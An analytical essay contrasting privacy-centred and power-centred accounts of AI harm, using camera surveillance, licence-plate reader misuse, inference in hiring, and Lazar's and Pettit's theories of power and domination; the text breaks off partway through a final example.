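# Privacy-centred and power-centred accounts of AI risk, and the harms each misses

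## Two accounts of what is wrong with an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use information about people to recognise faces, read number plates, sort job applicants and summarise private messages. Critics disagree about what harm these systems can do. Some are concerned with what becomes known about a person, while others are concerned with who gains control over other people and whether courts, rivals or voters can still restrain them. The two harms are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but one can occur without the other, and a law that addresses one may not address the other.

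The *privacy-centred account* is the view that the harm of an AI system lies in collecting information about individuals, inferring it from other data, or disclosing it. The injury is *exposure*, which occurs when someone learns, infers or reveals something about a person against that person's reasonable expectations. The *power-centred account* is the view that the harm lies in changing who can control whom and weakening the checks on those in control. A *check* is anything that can stop, delay or punish a holder of power, such as a court, a competitor, an election or an employee who can refuse an order.

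People usually call nearly all of this "privacy". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts social media posts about AI harms, puts 74,000 of them under that heading, in four groups: leaks of personal details, leaks of trade secrets and code, the use of people's data to train models, and surveillance. But a leaked trade secret exposes no individual, and people object to surveillance partly because of its chilling effect, which concerns what people dare to do as much as what anyone finds out.

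The two accounts differ on who is harmed, what the harm is, who is at fault, and what would fix it.

On the privacy-centred account, an identifiable person is harmed as soon as the wrong people learn something about them, even if those people never use the information. The fault lies with whoever collected, inferred or shared it. The remedies restrict the flow of information or set conditions on it, by requiring consent, collecting less data, deleting it sooner, encrypting it and penalising disclosure.

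On the power-centred account, an AI system harms everyone it makes easier to control, including people about whom it holds no data, because they lose some ability to resist, refuse or replace whoever runs it. The blame lies with whoever holds the power and whoever removed the checks on it or never built them, and the remedy is to put checks in place. Stalder (2002), in *Privacy is not the antidote to surveillance*, states this view unusually plainly. He argues that people should see data collection as a new landscape of social power rather than a string of individual trespasses in which "x has invaded y's privacy". He points out that democracies tame governments by making them answer to the governed, rather than by marking off areas where the law does not apply, and he wants the same accountability for anyone who gains power from personal data.

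### One camera system, varied twice

Suppose a city runs AI software on the footage from its street cameras. The software recognises people from one camera to the next, so an official can type in a name and get a map of where that person has been for the past month.

American police already have something close to this for cars. A Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), describes Flock, a company whose AI cameras read the number plates of passing cars. Flock told the Post that it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion scans a month. Officers can search these scans by typing in a plate number, without a warrant.

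The privacy complaint about the city starts with a resident who visits a clinic, a union office or a lover. Strangers could see each step of the journey, but the combined record shows an official the whole of it, and so reveals something no passer-by knew. On this account, that discovery harms the resident, and the city is at fault for keeping the record and the official for reading it. The remedy is to keep less data and make searches harder. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) applies this way of thinking to 321 AI incidents and finds surveillance in 150 of them. Among those 150, AI made surveillance worse in two ways that also occur in the imagined city: in 102 incidents it gathered information through sensors and devices around people, and in 32 it linked sources or increased the quantity of data.

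The power-centred account objects first that city hall can now find any opponent, reporter or whistleblower it likes. All residents have to reckon with that, including those nobody ever searches for. On this account, the council is partly at fault because it bought the system without requiring a judge or an auditor to oversee officials' searches. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), which treats surveillance as one of the ways people use AI to exercise power, stresses that watching people by hand takes labour and money, while automated watching takes little of either. The need for both used to limit surveillance, because a police chief who wanted to follow ten thousand people needed a large number of officers, any of whom might refuse or talk.

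In this basic version, the accounts differ more in emphasis than in policy. A warrant requirement, for example, both protects the resident's trail and restrains city hall. Two changes to the example make the accounts disagree more.

(a) *The anonymous counts.* The software in each camera now counts the people in view and discards the picture, so nobody can learn who was where. Only the mayor receives the counts. When the count in a square rises at an unusual hour, the mayor sends police to clear the square before a protest can form.

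The privacy questions have almost no answers here, because nobody has learned anything about an identifiable resident and there is no record to correct or delete. The answers to the power-centred questions hardly change. Would-be protesters have lost a means of opposing the mayor, and the mayor is at fault, along with whoever agreed that only one person should see the figures. A sensible remedy would be to publish the counts, which a privacy lawyer would not normally suggest, and to require a court order before police clear a square.

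*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) supports treating the two wrongs as distinct. It argues that surveillance can be wrong even where people have no expectation of privacy, and that their vulnerability to the watcher matters even if the watcher never acts. Political philosophers call this condition *domination*, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) is closer to the mayor's case. It describes how techniques that hide individuals' data during an AI system's development can leave people "un-seen" at that stage, even though the finished system is then used to observe them closely. It treats a difference in power as a defining feature of surveillance.

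A defender of the privacy-centred account could reply that a crowd has a privacy of its own, but would then give up the link to individuals that made the account distinctive. The defender would also have to explain why a mayor who counts heads from an open window does not wrong the crowd in a comparable way.

(b) *The clerk.* The system has tracing again, and this time it is well governed. Every search needs a case number, an outside auditor reads the logs, and anyone who misuses the system is fired. A clerk looks up a former partner anyway, learns where the partner now spends the night, tells no one, and is fired a week later.

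The privacy complaint in this case is complete, since it identifies a particular person, what was discovered about them, and who was responsible. The power-centred account gives much less reason to object, because nobody's power over the city has changed and the check worked, though late. Cases like this do happen. *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that a police department's own audit caught an officer who had allegedly used the system to track her boyfriend's ex-wife. Morales, reporting for CNN, describes a Kentucky officer whom Flock's new AI auditing tool flagged, but allegedly only after more than 2,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend, which is a great deal of exposure before a check works.

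Much depends on whether a system is "well governed", though, and many real ones are not. The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, has collected dozens of such incidents, and its *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) notes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them. Most surfaced because the victims complained. In one of the Post's cases, a small-town police chief in Georgia looked up the plates of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. A judge refused the ex-girlfriend a restraining order because she could not prove ongoing abuse, and the chief ran the police force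 she would have complained to.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Post that this asymmetry of power is a large part of the danger, because the victim need only believe that he could be watching at any moment. This is domination of one person by another, and a power-centred writer can fairly count it among the harms their account covers. So in the clerk's case, privacy is the sole complaint only while the checks really work.

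The two accounts also favour different remedies. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, regards some misuse as inevitable and concentrates on tools that catch offenders afterwards. Someone who cares only about checks on power might accept that if the punishment were reliable enough to deter misuse. But the punishment comes after people have already been exposed, so someone who cares about exposure has a reason to prefer the warrant requirement that the Institute for Justice wants.

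### Sorting the cases

Exposure may or may not occur, and control may or may not shift, so there are four possible cases. Data protection law (rules on processing information about identifiable people) and competition law are remedies rather than harms, so each is grouped with the kind of harm it most obviously addresses.

| | Control shifts | Control stays roughly where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The city's tracing system; police searches and bulk interception of communications; government analysis of bought and pooled data; the unmasking of anonymous writers | The clerk's search; sexual deepfakes; the mishandled personal records that European data protection law addresses |
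| No exposure | The mayor's counts; the market dominance that competition law addresses; contact tracing and chatbot-log analysis designed to hide identities; AI-enabled coups; gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems | Harms outside both accounts, such as a medical chatbot's wrong dose |

Several of these placements are open to dispute. A sexual deepfake is fabricated, so it reveals no true fact about its victim, and someone who reads "exposure" strictly would take it out of the top row. Someone who sees such images as a way of driving women out of public life would move it to the left. Identifying an anonymous writer causes a different kind of problem when a government ministry does it than when a bored stranger does. A dominant firm that combines two sets of customer records may be able to infer things that neither set showed, which would count as exposure.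 Identity-hiding designs belong on the left only if the designer or operator gains real control from them. People planning a coup would presumably want to know where their opponents were, so a coup could involve exposure too.

### Orwell, Kafka and the database

The contrast is older than the present wave of AI. Solove (2001), in *Privacy and Power*, drew a version of it for the computer databases that marketers, credit agencies and government offices were then compiling on almost everyone. Journalists, politicians and judges kept comparing these databases to Big Brother, the government in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which can watch citizens through a "telescreen" in every home without their knowing when. Solove thought the comparison suited police searches and wiretaps but misdescribed databases.

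Solove gave three reasons why the Big Brother metaphor fits commercial databases poorly. Marketers want to study people's individuality and profit from it, whereas Big Brother wants to crush it. Computers do most of the watching, and Solove held that observation troubles people mainly when it involves human judgement. Most of the stored details, such as hobbies and marital status, are also innocuous. If surveillance harms people by uncovering secrets and frightening them out of forbidden behaviour, it is hard to say what is wrong with recording such details.

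Solove proposed Franz Kafka's *The Trial* instead. Josef K. wakes to find officials in his room who tell him he is under arrest but do not know why. A court has a file on him that he may not read. He spends the novel trying to learn the charge, but never does, and two officials kill him. No one in the book appears to have a plan for him. Solove saw in the novel a picture of power as an unequal relationship, in which an indifferent organisation makes decisions about people without giving them any say, knowledge or means of responding.

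The two images lead to different remedies. Amazon, for example, was already recommending books based on past purchases. If the problem is surveillance, the obvious remedy is to limit what Amazon collects, but customers would then lose a service that Solove himself found helpful. On the powerlessness account, the problem is that Amazon can do as it likes with the data. The company had just rewritten its privacy policy so that it could transfer customers' information if it sold assets or went bankrupt. Solove therefore asked for limits on how companies use data, better security, and a rule that companies get people's agreement first and give them a real range of choices.

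Orwell fits the privacy account only loosely, as Kafka does the power account. Solove says that the Big Brother metaphor "understands privacy in terms of power"; the telescreen exists to produce obedience. He objected to a legal tradition that had focused on secrets and their disclosure, and he thought the metaphor reinforced that focus. He also still called Josef K.'s predicament a privacy problem. The case that he said best illustrated bureaucratic carelessness is a clear example of exposure, in which an employee of the internet company AOL confirmed to a Navy paralegal which sailor owned an account whose profile said "gay", and the Navy moved to discharge him. The mayor with the anonymous counts fits neither novel well, because the mayor shares Big Brother's purpose but cannot use the counts to tell one citizen from another.

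The literary comparison had doubters before the article appeared. The Daily Princetonian (2001) quoted the computer scientist Edward Felten, who thought neither book was a perfect analogy. It also reported that Stanley Corngold, who taught Kafka at Princeton, saw no parallel between worries about internet privacy and the incidents of *The Trial*. One answer, in Solove's article, is that metaphors direct attention and need not match in detail. His remark about machines is less convincing now. Being watched by a computer seemed mild in 2001 because no one was judging. The absence of a human observer is little comfort when the software also does the judging, and Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, describe machine-learning systems that make an ever-wider range of decisions about people's lives.

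Solove and Hartzog also show why the two accounts are best treated as simplified types. They divide privacy law into an "Individual Control Model", which gives people rights over their own data, and a "Societal Structure Model", which restrains the organisations that hold it. They favour the second model, and say that on this view privacy is "first and foremost about power". Solove favoured an opt-in rule in 2001, but by 2024 he was warning that companies will lure people into opting in.

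Many other writers hold parts of both accounts. Marwick, in *Privacy Without Power*, argues that no one can understand privacy without understanding power, because the authorities disproportionately watch groups they have labelled dangerous. Bennett (2011), in *In Defense of Privacy*, supports the older concept against criticism that he says had become fashionable among surveillance scholars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) connects the accounts causally by listing the loss of privacy among the things that might speed up *power concentration*, a shift of control over others into fewer hands. On that view, exposure matters because of what it leads to. That is a good reason to worry about the city's tracing system, but it means the clerk's former partner has no complaint, because nothing further came of the exposure.

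## What privacy theories count as harm

Almost any privacy theorist would condemn the clerk who looked up a former partner, but theorists give different reasons why this was wrong. Those reasons lead to different conclusions once software can infer facts that nobody disclosed.

A hiring example from Kasy's *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* shows the differences. In it, employers want to screen out applicants who are likely to have children or elderly relatives to care for. The applicants know this and keep quiet about their plans. Suppose one employer buys AI software that predicts those plans from other information, and interviews only applicants predicted to have no such duties.

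### Control, access and context

Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, people are harmed when information about them is shared without their consent. Solove and Hartzog think Westin may have done more than anyone to shape the Individual Control Model, the approach to privacy law that they reject. If a job applicant agreed that a shopping site could sell her purchase history, a control theorist can object little when the employer's software uses it. The theory applies less clearly to what the software infers from that history, because she cannot decide who may know a fact that she has told no one.

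Ruth Gavison (1980) and Anita Allen (1988) treated privacy as a condition people are in, whether or not they chose it. For Gavison, it concerns how accessible we are to others: how much they know about us, how much attention they pay us and how physically close they can get. Allen's definition also covers access to people's mental states, and access through surveillance devices as well as the senses, so it suits software that claims to read emotions from faces. On both accounts, someone who broadcasts her whole life online has hardly any privacy, although on Westin's view she has full control. An access theorist can say that the hiring software reduces an applicant's privacy as soon as the employer can infer that she is probably pregnant, whatever she signed. But a doctor's diagnosis also reduces her privacy, so the theory needs a further account of which losses are wrong.

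In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, every social setting has norms about how information should move, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or legal compulsion. When a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant, the flow fits the norms of medical care. If the doctor tells her employer, the subject and the information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the new flow breaks those norms whether or not pregnancy is "private" in general.

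The hiring software is a problem for Nissenbaum's theory because nobody sends the employer anything about a pregnancy. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) report that Nissenbaum limits the theory to information with a plain meaning, such as a person's age, which leaves out browsing records and whatever a system infers from them. They add that a theory based on norms cannot condemn a practice that has become normal, even after new technology makes it dangerous. This second objection is too strong, because Nissenbaum also lets critics judge norms by whether they serve the purposes of the setting. A defender could argue that hiring exists to match people to work and that guesses about future children do not help, but this argument relies on the purpose of hiring and hardly uses the theory's five parameters.

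Gajavalli and colleagues would define privacy by the harms it prevents. They asked 400 students about AI systems that infer personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or who will make the best employee. The students expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but they were much less inclined to call such data private. This is some evidence that people object to how others use their data as well as to its disclosure. However, the researchers gave students a list of 14 harms, so the answers show what students fear when prompted rather than how often the harms occur. Students also expected inferences about creativity and motivation to produce biased decisions in education but not in hiring, and Nissenbaum would predict roughly this dependence on setting.

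### Sixteen activities and many small harms

Daniel Solove gave up looking for a single definition of privacy. His *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) instead lists activities that cause what people recognise as privacy problems, on the principle that members of a family can resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Time's *What Is ‘Privacy’* sets out the 16 activities under Solove's four headings. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the hiring case.

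| Heading | Activities | A possible example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Surveillance, interrogation | Software records applicants' expressions during a video interview |
| Information processing | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | The employer combines address records with purchase histories and does not tell applicants |
| Information dissemination | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | The software company passes a false prediction to other employers |
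| Invasion | Intrusion, decisional interference | A recruiter phones an applicant at home to ask about family plans |

(Solove uses "exposure" more narrowly than the privacy-centred account does. He means revealing things like nudity or grief.)

The list handles the software better than the definitions do, because it includes combining scattered facts as a separate problem, even if every fact was already public. It also covers problems of power. Solove (2026) holds in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that surveillance has a chilling effect and also gives the watchers too much power.

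In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Danielle Citron and Solove shifted from classifying activities to classifying their consequences, which they sorted into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, harm to autonomy, harm to relationships, and discrimination. They argued that courts overlook many of these harms because each victim loses so little. A company's carelessness with data might make one customer spend half an hour on the phone, which hardly seems worth a lawsuit, but if it does the same to ten million customers, they lose five million hours in total.

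The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly flagged people in its files as possible terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, but rejected the claims of 6,332 others whose reports had stayed in the files. Citron and Solove replied that false records can cost people loans and jobs, and that anyone would be distressed to find such a label. The court's decision about the 6,332 was reasonable if harm requires an outsider to learn something. A power-centred writer can object more easily, because TransUnion could have sent the false reports to lenders at any time.

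### What 900 people reveal about the other 100

In all of these theories, the victim is usually the person the data is about. With machine learning, people can also be harmed through data about others, because a model learns patterns from some people and applies them to other people.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work. A research firm asks them, in confidence, whether they expect to be caring for someone within three years. Of the 1,000, 900 answer and 100 refuse. Address records are public, so anyone can see which of them have recently moved to a larger home. The true position, which nobody knows in full, is this:

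| | The 900 who answered | The 100 who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recent movers who expect to be carers | 306 of 360 | 33 of 40 |
| Others who expect to be carers | 54 of 540 | 7 of 60 |
| People the model gets right | 792 (88%) | 86 (86%) |

A model trained on the 900 answers learns the rule that movers will be carers and others will not. The rule is correct for 88% of the people who answered and 86% of those who refused. Without it, the best guess would be that none of the refusers will be carers, which is correct for only 60% of them. The employer can therefore make a good guess about the refusers from their addresses, even though they told nobody anything.

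Kasy calls this a *data externality*. Each person who shares data improves predictions about similar people, who had no say in it. In Kasy's notation, the prediction is *Ŷ = X·β*, where *Y* is the sensitive fact, *X* the public features, and *β* the weights that connect them. The employer can learn *β* from strangers' data, so it does not need an applicant's *Y*. Fixed rules that use only a person's own file do not create this externality.

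No applicant can prevent it alone. If one of the 306 had refused, the model would have learned from 305 movers out of 359, which is still 85%. Even a large boycott might fail, since the model would learn the same rule from 90 answers in the same proportions. The example assumes that refusers resemble everyone else. If people refuse because they are planning children, the rule will be less accurate for them, but an employer who knows who refused can treat the refusal as a clue.

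Cofone points out in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* that people who have never used TikTok or Instagram are not anonymous to those platforms, because the behaviour of similar users reveals so much about them.

The refusers' complaint is hard to fit into the older theories. They kept control of their answers, and none of those answers flowed anywhere. An access theorist can at least say that the 33 movers who will be carers are more exposed than before, and the privacy-centred account also covers them because it counts inference as exposure. But seven of the movers who refused do not expect to care for anyone. The employer has learned nothing true about those seven, yet they lose the same interview for the same reason.

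Better anonymisation would not protect them. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to results so that they come out almost the same whether or not any one person took part. A differentially private survey might report 303 or 308 movers instead of 306, and the rule would stay the same. Kasy argues that the technique can leave people collectively worse off because it removes each person's reason to withhold their data. He compares it to subsidising carbon emissions to make up for the harm of climate change.

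### Remedies that do not rely on consent

Kasy concludes that the people the data describe should decide together what others may collect, which patterns they may look for and what the resulting systems should aim at. One way to do this is a citizens' council, in which a random sample of those affected receive pay and expert advice and then make binding decisions. This is already close to the power-centred account, because it puts a check on whoever sets the model's objective and would make sense even if the model's owner kept no personal records.

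The hiring example suggests that Kasy's claim that democratic control is the only way to make AI serve everyone is too strong. Kasy says that the job seekers would collectively have been better off withholding their data. If the number of jobs is fixed, that is true of the 400 movers but not of the other 600, who now have 400 fewer rivals. About six in ten members of a council drawn by lot would therefore stand to gain from the software, though they might still vote against it after hearing from the people it shuts out. The movers would probably be safer with a law that forbids employers to reject carers and a court that enforces it.

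Salomé Viljoen pays more attention to divisions of this kind. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) separates the "vertical" relation between a person and whoever collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data groups together. The 900 and the 100 are horizontally related, and a contract between an applicant and the research firm does not address that relation. As Angel and Calo summarise the theory in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), horizontal relations can subordinate groups that are already worse off, and Viljoen looks beyond privacy law to democratic institutions for a remedy. Viljoen also stresses that data produces social benefits. A model trained on 900 patients may help diagnose the 100 who stayed out of the study, so a rule that let every person veto every use would lose much of that benefit.

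Solove and Hartzog distrust consent for a different reason. Kafka's characters submit to authority without being forced and then blame themselves. Solove and Hartzog admit that Kafka exaggerates, but they think people who get control over their data will give it up again, even after the law has cleaned up manipulative design. The alternatives they favour include a duty of loyalty to the people whose data an organisation holds, and entitlements that nobody can sign away. Gajavalli and colleagues explain the same behaviour less gloomily. They say so much work and social life now runs through digital services that people have no real way to refuse. If that is right, better alternatives to those services might restore some control. The 100 refusers had a real choice, chose carefully and still lost, so they support Solove and Hartzog's conclusion more strongly than Kafka does.

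Cofone (2024), in *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, would make companies liable for the harm they cause, whatever their customers agreed to. People cannot foresee what software will infer about them. Legislators cannot foresee it all either, so a list of banned practices will have gaps. He compares this liability to that of careless drivers, who must answer for a crash even if they kept to the speed limit. The employer would likewise have to answer for what it did to the movers, even if every form was in order. Cofone also rejects the view that privacy is valuable but its loss matters only when someone suffers material damage, which he calls the privacy fallacy.

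Proving the harm would be difficult, because a mover who gets no interview hears nothing and may never learn that a model exists. Elettra Bietti, one of Cofone's critics, doubts that liability after the event can deal with systemic harms. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, agrees that a biased hiring system may gradually narrow a group's opportunities without rejecting an obviously qualified candidate. He therefore wants liability to be collective, and he also wants rules in advance, including audits and some outright bans. He would define the harm as exploiting people through their personal information, which keeps the link to privacy.

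Another of Cofone's examples has less to do with privacy. Thirty years ago, thousands of bank tellers used their own judgement about who should get a mortgage, and now the few people who design credit-scoring systems make much of that decision. This shift concentrates power, and it would have happened even if no bank had ever leaked a record. The example leaves out that the shift can also make prejudice easier to detect. A prejudiced teller was hard to catch, but an auditor can test a scoring system on thousands of invented applicants if someone can make the bank give the auditor access.

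Carissa Véliz's *Privacy Is Power* (2020) connects the two accounts most directly. Véliz argues that whoever holds data about people can predict and influence them, so letting companies hold it gives power to the wealthy and letting governments hold it makes authoritarian rule more likely. She wants to end the trade in personal data and ban personalised advertising. Her account of how data leads to power is often right, and it explains what the employer gains from its software. It explains less about the cases of the clerk, who gained no lasting power, and the mayor, whose counts identified nobody.

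### Does "privacy" now cover too much?

Writers on privacy now treat discrimination, manipulation and unaccountable power as privacy problems. Angel and Calo object that this label no longer identifies what is distinctive about these problems. They argue that, on Solove's approach, a harm becomes a privacy harm when enough of the right people call it one. The legal scholar Arthur Miller warned about computer-aided manipulation in the early 1970s, but Solove left it out of his 2006 taxonomy and then included it in his 2022 list with Citron. That list omits unfair automated procedures and the fragmentation of public debate, although both also involve personal data.

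Angel and Calo see practical problems with treating discrimination as a privacy harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission may be the better agency for information privacy, while the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division knows more about discrimination. Protecting privacy and preventing discrimination can also conflict. To find out whether the hiring software is biased against carers, an auditor has to know which applicants are carers, which is what the applicants wanted to hide. Angel and Calo say that if both aims are called privacy, courts and lawmakers have no way to decide which should take priority.

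Solove replies that "privacy" is only an umbrella term, and that a problem can be partly about privacy and partly about something else. Changing the label does not remove conflicts between values, which also exist within "liberty" and "free speech". He argues that narrow definitions do damage, as in the TransUnion case, and says he cannot think of a broad one that led to less protection. He also considers it a success that privacy laws have begun to cover "dark patterns", designs that impair people's ability to choose.

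He is right about the conflicts, since the auditor's problem is just as hard with two labels as with one. His claim about damage is less secure, because Angel and Calo do offer abortion as an example. *Roe v. Wade* rested on a right to privacy, and when the Supreme Court overruled it in *Dobbs* (2022), the majority pointed out that the Constitution does not mention privacy. Angel and Calo suggest that liberty or equality might have been a stronger basis, but the same majority also dismissed an argument from sex equality, so a different label might not have saved the right to abortion.

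In *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone's Detriment*, Goldman describes California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on online services that children are likely to use, as a sprawling social regulation labelled as a privacy law. Goldman argues that it involves a privacy agency with no expertise in the subject and will leave people with less privacy. Solove replies to Goldman's general complaint by arguing that privacy experts are competent to deal with the privacy side of any question. That reply does not address laws that also regulate the other sides under the heading of privacy.

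Treating privacy as an umbrella term also concedes much of what Angel and Calo wanted. If the word only groups problems that resemble one another, it cannot explain what is wrong with any of them. In the hiring example, each wrong can occur without the others. If the employer discovered a pregnancy and hired the applicant anyway, she would be exposed but not discriminated against. Applicants who announced their plans and were turned away would suffer discrimination, though the employer had exposed nothing. If the employer bought the software and never ran it, it would still have power over applicants, which is domination. Deleting the data would not help the applicants who had announced their plans, and a ban on rejecting carers would not help the one whose pregnancy the employer discovered. Solove would not deny this, since he thinks it is more useful to describe particular problems. Someone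 drafting a law needs those descriptions, and it matters much less which of the problems count as privacy problems.

Angel and Calo's own test also does a poor job of separating privacy problems from other problems. It requires an observation that exposes individuals to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless. Solove objects that this excludes the case of someone who posts an ex-spouse's secrets online, since nobody may have observed anything and the two knew as much about each other. This is a serious omission, because disclosing secrets is one of the clearest privacy harms. By contrast, the mayor's anonymous counts arguably meet the test, because the mayor watches the square, nobody else sees the figures and would-be protesters are worse off.

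Calo's earlier proposal in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011) handles these cases better. It recognises two main kinds of harm: the unwelcome sense of being watched, and the unexpected or forced use of information about a person against that person. The second kind covers the case of the ex-spouse. It also covers the seven movers the model got wrong, because the employer used their addresses against them even though the conclusion was false.

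Solove also complains that Angel and Calo never define "powerless", even though nearly every relationship is unequal to some degree. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to Solove's own remark that surveillance gives watchers too much power. Anyone who explains privacy in terms of power has to say how much power is too much, and which inequalities wrong the people with less of it.

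## What power theories count as harm

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes two meanings of "power". *Power to* is the ability to get things done, and AI gives people plenty of it. For example, someone who cannot draw can now produce a decent illustration. Lazar thinks this kind of power mostly raises familiar questions about fair shares. The power-centred account is about *power over*, which is a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do, whether by threatening him, removing his alternatives or changing his mind.

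### More power, fewer hands, weaker checks

The claim that AI "concentrates power" may mean that a person or organisation has gained more power over others, that power has passed into fewer hands, or that the checks on it have weakened. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a similar division in *The Digital Gorilla* when they ask where AI disturbs established authority, concentrates power or erodes accountability. These changes often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

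Workplace monitoring can give an employer more power. Managers who are allowed to read staff emails have never had time to read many of them. Lazar notes that businesses using Microsoft's Office365 can now set software to scan employees' communications for breaches of the rules. The same employer, answerable to the same courts in employment disputes, can now act on almost everything its staff write.

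Bail software can concentrate power. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Lazar points out that nobody used to be able to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can do so by choosing which definition of fairness the software uses. Judges could already jail defendants, so the power over each defendant may not have grown, but one company now influences thousands of decisions.

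Checks on power can weaken even when the power itself stays the same. For example, a welfare office whose caseworkers used to write down their reasons for refusing a claim might switch to a model whose results nobody can explain. The office would have the same power over the same claimants, but an appeal tribunal would no longer have any reasons to examine for mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that the standards courts use to review official decisions still assume a human official.

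Many real cases involve more than one of these changes, and a seizure of the state with the help of AI would involve all three. Lazar's example of a car lease involves two. If a driver misses a payment, software disables the car until payments resume. The lender has more power because the penalty is now certain. It also faces one less check, because debt collection was slow and unreliable, which gave the driver time to show that the lender had made a mistake. But power has not passed into fewer hands, since a hundred competing lenders could all use the same software. Breaking up the largest lender would therefore do little for the driver. A rule requiring notice and a hearing before anyone disables a car would help more. Similarly, competition in bail software would reduce Northpointe's influence but would not give defendants a way to challenge their scores.

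### Lazar on what would justify the power

Lazar's "automatic authorities" are automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others by determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Software affects what people have when it helps allocate housing, visas or loans, or decide who stays in jail. It affects what they know when a search engine ranks sources or a social media feed promotes one post and hides another. It affects their options when a designer makes some behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. Meta, for instance, put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world so that other users could not sexually assault it.

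Few people would want Meta to remove that boundary, which suggests that power over others is not bad in itself. How much it matters depends on its *degree* (how strongly it affects someone), its *scope* (how much of the person's life it covers) and its *concentration* (how many people one holder can affect). A small degree of power can matter a great deal if it is concentrated enough. Suppose ten million people vote in an election that would otherwise have been tied. A platform that changes the mind of one in 500 voters on one side moves 10,000 votes, so its preferred candidate wins by 20,000 even though the platform had very little power over any particular voter.

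Lazar holds that even well-meant power needs a justification, because it conflicts with three things people value: individual freedom, equal standing among citizens, and a community's ability to govern itself. Good results can outweigh these objections, but the objections disappear entirely only if people use the power for the right ends, in the right way, and with the authority to do so. He calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

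During the COVID-19 pandemic, search engines and social media platforms had to decide which health information to show first. Their aims seemed broadly good, so they may have met the "what" standard. To meet the "how" standard, a platform would also have to treat similar sources alike, explain its choices, let people contest them and face removal for persistent misconduct. The "who" standard would require a justification for letting a few employees of private companies make these decisions for whole countries. A better ranking algorithm would not provide one. Lazar makes the same complaint about efforts to make language models "safe" or "aligned", which he thinks often address only what the power is for.

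It is harder to say who would pass the "who" standard. A health ministry has a better claim to public authority than a search company, but many people would not want a ministry ranking criticism of its own policies. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that governing people through algorithms can be legitimate, and does not propose getting rid of that power. With so much information online, somebody has to build a system to rank it, and no ranking is neutral.

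The holder of power may also be a machine. Lazar suggests that a system has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone's effective control. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear examples. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and businesses. Treating AI systems as holders of power creates a problem for a theory concerned with accountability, because a company could blame its model for decisions that the company was free to change. Lazar's condition about effective control guards against that excuse, provided that courts ask what the company could have controlled as well as what it did control.

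### The kindly master

Lazar's objection from freedom draws partly on Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to develop the modern theory of domination. The theory's standard example is a group of slaves whose master may legally whip them whenever he likes, but is good-natured and almost always leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out the stranger consequence that a slave who learned to read the master's moods and keep on his good side would be growing freer.

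Isaiah Berlin held that people are free in a choice only if every option is an open door. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that an open door is not enough if a doorkeeper can shut it at will. Anyone who walks through does so with the doorkeeper's permission, and the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control. Pettit had earlier defined one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices open to the other. Hamilton (2025) applies this definition to AI in *Digital Domination*.

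Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that stores everything a woman has told it over five years, including her debts, drinking and doubts about her marriage. The company guards the records well and has never sold them or used them against her. On the privacy-centred account, she has little to complain about, because she shared the information herself and the company has kept it confidential.

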